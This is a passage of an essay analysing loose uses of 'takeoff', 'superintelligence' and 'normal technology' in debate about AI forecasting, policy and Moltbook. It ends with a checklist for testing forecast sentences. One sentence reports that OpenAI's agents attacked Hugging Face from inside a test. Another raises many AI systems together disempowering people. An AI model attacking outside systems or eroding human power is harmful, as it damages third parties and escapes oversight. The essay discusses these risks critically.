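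By 2026 Sacks was arguing about responsibility. When Anthropic warned in June that AI might soon design and train its own successors, he accused the company of issuing such warnings only to "race ahead anyway", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. In September, after Amodei proposed to "pace the frontier", Sacks told him and Altman to "go ahead". The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes him as adding, "You are the ones setting it." A year earlier he had counted five companies at the frontier. Now he was addressing two, perhaps only because their leaders had written about slowing down.

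Sacks had given up his White House post in May and was by then a co-chair of the president's science and technology council. He said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that the risks could be managed. He also told AI companies, "If you can't control it, then don't do it." He neither repeated nor withdrew his verdict on takeoff in any of these remarks. His argument no longer depended on that verdict, because a company can be responsible for a dangerous model whether or not its rivals have one too.

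In public debate, the claim that no single AI will pull far ahead of the others is easy to confuse with the claim that AI will not recursively improve itself. Prakash Narayanan, a podcast host who debated the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira in November 2026, made only the first claim. As Shapira recounts in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Narayanan expected recursive self-improvement within a year but put the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He argued that AI was a "multiplayer game" and that a market in which somebody has to pay for every data centre would stop any one AI from dominating the future.

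Competition is a reason to doubt that a single AI will take control, but it can't justify putting the risk from AI at zero. Many AI systems could together leave people with little power, much as several competing firms can put a town's old employer out of business. He and Sacks reached similar conclusions about a lone superintelligence, though they disagreed about the mechanism that was supposed to produce it.

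### One definition and two verdicts

After OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, a commentator who posts as Teortaxes wrote that it was time people in machine learning learned what "takeoff speeds" meant. He quoted Christiano's test for a slow takeoff and added, "That's slow. We're in the early stages of it." Kokotajlo replied that he still expected a fast takeoff by that definition, and that recent progress had made him more confident.

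Both thought AI was advancing quickly. Kokotajlo's argument goes like this:

1. Superintelligence is probably only a few years away.
2. Once it exists, world output will double in a year or less.
3. For the takeoff to be slow, weaker AI must first spread through the economy and double its output over four years.
4. The sooner superintelligence comes, the less time there is for that.

Faster progress in AI makes a "slow" takeoff less likely, even if each model is only a little better than the last. Suppose world output grows by 3% in 2026 and first doubles within a year in 2030. For the takeoff to be slow, output would have to double over the four years from 2026 to 2029, which means growing by about 25% a year from 2027 to 2029.

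Teortaxes could not have known that a slow takeoff had begun, because an economy growing at 3% a year is consistent with a slow takeoff, a fast takeoff or no takeoff.

Kokotajlo's second step is the questionable one. If superintelligence arrived in 2028 but laws, construction and caution held output growth to 20% a year from 2029 to 2032, output would double over those four years. If it then doubled in a single year for the first time in 2033, the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's test, even though superintelligence had already existed for four years. Kokotajlo's forecast therefore depends on both how soon superintelligence arrives and how quickly it could change the physical economy.

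Another participant tried to settle the matter using the market value of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, as a loose proxy for the wealth AI creates. The takeoff would count as slow if that value kept doubling or tripling every year, and fast if it quadrupled. The participant warned that the arithmetic was probably wrong and that the measure certainly was. More seriously, they doubted that such fine distinctions matched what people had originally cared about, and suspected that in a classic fast takeoff GDP would be obsolete before anyone collected the data.

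### "Takeoff-adjacent"

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to one another, became famous at the end of January 2026. On 30 January, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called it "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". Axios' *No humans needed* (2026) and Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* both quote this remark, and Platformer adds that the screenshots he was quoting turned out to be fake.

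Karpathy hedged twice by describing Moltbook as only adjacent to a takeoff, and to one from science fiction. Fortune (2026) reports that in a later post he said he didn't know that a coordinated "skynet" was coming, though Moltbook resembled "the toddler version", the early stages of many takeoff stories. Within days he was calling Moltbook a "dumpster fire".

People who repeated Karpathy's sentence dropped his hedges. BitcoinNews (2026) misquoted it and then explained that when Karpathy says "takeoff", "he means we are crossing a threshold", though he had not mentioned a threshold. Elon Musk went further, saying the launch ushered in the "very early stages of the singularity". An Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026) described the singularity as the point when AI could surpass human intelligence, a much weaker idea than Vinge's.

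None of the four claims in FOOM applies to Moltbook. The agents ran on models that companies had already released, and talking to one another did not make those models more capable. The closest earlier idea is Vinge's network that wakes up, but the agents' posts about religion and memory are poor evidence of that, especially when people could pose as agents. Big Technology described the site as not quite the takeoff of science fiction "but perhaps a preview". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, more narrowly called it a "wright brothers demo" of agents interacting at scale, a comparison that describes what somebody had built and leaves open how far it would go.

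People also apply "takeoff" to their own work. In March 2026, Shapira guessed in *Liron's 700% Productivity Increase* that an AI coding tool had made him 700% faster, or eight times as fast, and then discussed whether we were in the takeoff. Such a gain can be real and still be weak evidence of takeoff, because programming is only one part of most work and because there is no feedback loop unless the programs improve AI.

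### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the whole framework. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They use the title phrase to describe today's AI, to predict the foreseeable future and to prescribe how to treat AI. Their "normal" includes major technologies such as electricity and the Internet.

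Their main reason is that a technology passes through several stages before it changes much. Narayanan sets them out in slides on the World Bank's website:

- Invention produces new methods and capabilities, such as large language models.
- Innovation turns them into products, such as a code editor with AI in it.
- Diffusion has two parts. Individuals first try the product, and organisations and habits later adapt to it.

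A benchmark measures the first stage, and Narayanan argues that it doesn't show whether a product is useful. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in their newsletter that "AGI is not a milestone" because no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

If that is right, questions about timelines and takeoff speeds are badly chosen, because both assume that some level of AI matters far more than the others. Listing Narayanan and Kapoor as believers in a slow takeoff would also be a mistake.

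Suppose, for example, that a new method takes two years to invent, three to turn into a product and twenty to spread, for a total of 25 years. If AI cuts the invention to a month, the total is still about 23 years. If it also cuts the product stage to a month, the total is a little over 20. An intelligence explosion inside the laboratories would matter much less to the economy than people might expect from the name, unless AI could also speed up the spread.

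The AI Futures Project thinks the looser meanings could change public arguments about AI. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group says the public sees its members as "the 'AI will be fast' people" and Narayanan and Kapoor as the slow ones, and that this is pretty close to the truth. The two sides disagree most about recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project expects a self-improvement loop to begin within 2 to 10 years and to end with AI so capable that calculations about what it "can't possibly do" no longer apply. The group argues that past rates of diffusion reflect how quickly people learn, persuade one another and build things, and that a superintelligence might do all of those itself.

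This answer assumes what is in dispute, that ability can grow far enough to overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also has a gap, because diffusion is a good guide to economic effects but some dangers can arise before a system is adopted. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 from inside a test, before anybody had adopted them as a product. The damage was limited, so the episode isn't evidence of a takeoff, but it shows that a system can affect the world at the first stage.

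In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts more of their forecast. She thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but she asks whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. She also objects to the move from "impacts arrive gradually" to "AI is continuous with past technologies" and then to "AI is normal". The objection holds for the last step, because a slow change can still be unprecedented, as farming was even though it spread over thousands of years.

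The dispute has consequences for law. Narayanan and Kapoor want policy that makes society resilient, and they warn that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things worse if AI is a normal technology. A course page at Aalborg University says Denmark can mostly adapt its existing rules if AI is normal but may need new institutions if it is exceptional. The page also says this question underlies all AI policy, which is too broad because, as a reviewer for the law journal Jotwell points out, laws about present harms such as deepfakes would be needed either way.

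The same reviewer admires the label as fit for a bumper sticker and predicts that it will lead to "constructive misinterpretation". "Normal" sounds reassuring to anyone who hasn't read the definition, which is the problem Raemon found with "slow". The claim is also hard to disprove, because "the foreseeable future" has no end date and someone could answer any surprising new capability by saying that it hasn't spread yet.

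### How much harm does this do?

One view of these cases is that loose terms let speakers claim to have been proved right whenever they like. Sacks could call a forecast wrong before its date, and Musk could cite a forum for chatbots as grounds for announcing a singularity. In *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, Mowshowitz feared that Washington was quickly deciding that AGI was no longer a worry. He suspected that this suited people who wanted American companies to race for market share. If so, the loose meaning helped the argument for that policy.

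It is harder to show that the looser meaning of "takeoff" changed the policy. People who already want light regulation will choose whichever meaning makes light regulation look safe, and people who want a ban can do the same with "superintelligence". Sacks could have made the same case from the benchmark scores without using the word "takeoff".

The other view is that words broaden all the time, and that this does little harm where a document states its own test. Anthropic's engineers can check whether progress has doubled without agreeing on what "takeoff" means, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would apply at 10²⁶ operations regardless of how senators understood "superintelligence". The loose usage in Karpathy's joke about Moltbook placed no duty on anyone.

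The second view is mostly right about rules but less convincing about public argument, since many people hear the word and never see the test. When Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote in November 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving", Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* had to explain that he didn't mean Trump's new name for AI. Readers who saw only Wang's post didn't get that explanation. The most damaging verdicts are "wrong", "disproven" and "it has begun", because the speaker is claiming that a test has been passed or failed without ever having given one.

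Forecasters can be unreliable even when they name a clear endpoint. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* noted that Musk had said in nearly every year from 2015 to 2025 that full self-driving was about a year away, and suspected AI executives of the same habit. The commenter could show that Musk's forecasts had failed only because he had given dates.

### Reading one sentence

Any statement of this kind is worth checking for its endpoint, timescale, probability and mechanism, and for whether it concerns one actor or many. For example, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 458* in May that "we might soon be able to build" an AI that "may be smart enough to develop its own successor", and that the resulting recursive self-improvement "would utterly transform the economy and the broader world".

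- **Endpoint.** There are two, an AI that can develop its successor and a transformed world. Clark doesn't specify whether people would still help with the first, or how much change would count as the second.
- **Clock.** "Soon" applies to the first endpoint. The second has no date, so the sentence fits a takeoff of a week or of thirty years.
- **Probability.** "Might" and "may" are separate hedges. If each means 70%, the chance of both is 49%. "Would" has no hedge at all, so once the loop starts, Clark treats the transformation as certain.
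- **One actor or many.** "We" could mean Anthropic, the industry or humanity. The sentence makes no claim that one project will pull ahead.
- **Mechanism.** This is explicit, but Clark gives no reason to think that the returns are high enough. It is Good's fourth step again, with "would" in place of "unquestionably".

Neither Sacks's evidence about competing companies nor another ordinary year of economic growth would therefore count against Clark's sentence. To make it a testable forecast, Clark would have to write something like this, with his own numbers: "There is a 50% chance that by the end of 2028 some company's AI will train a better successor without human researchers. If that happens, there is a 60% chance that world output will grow by more than 20% in at least one of the following five years."
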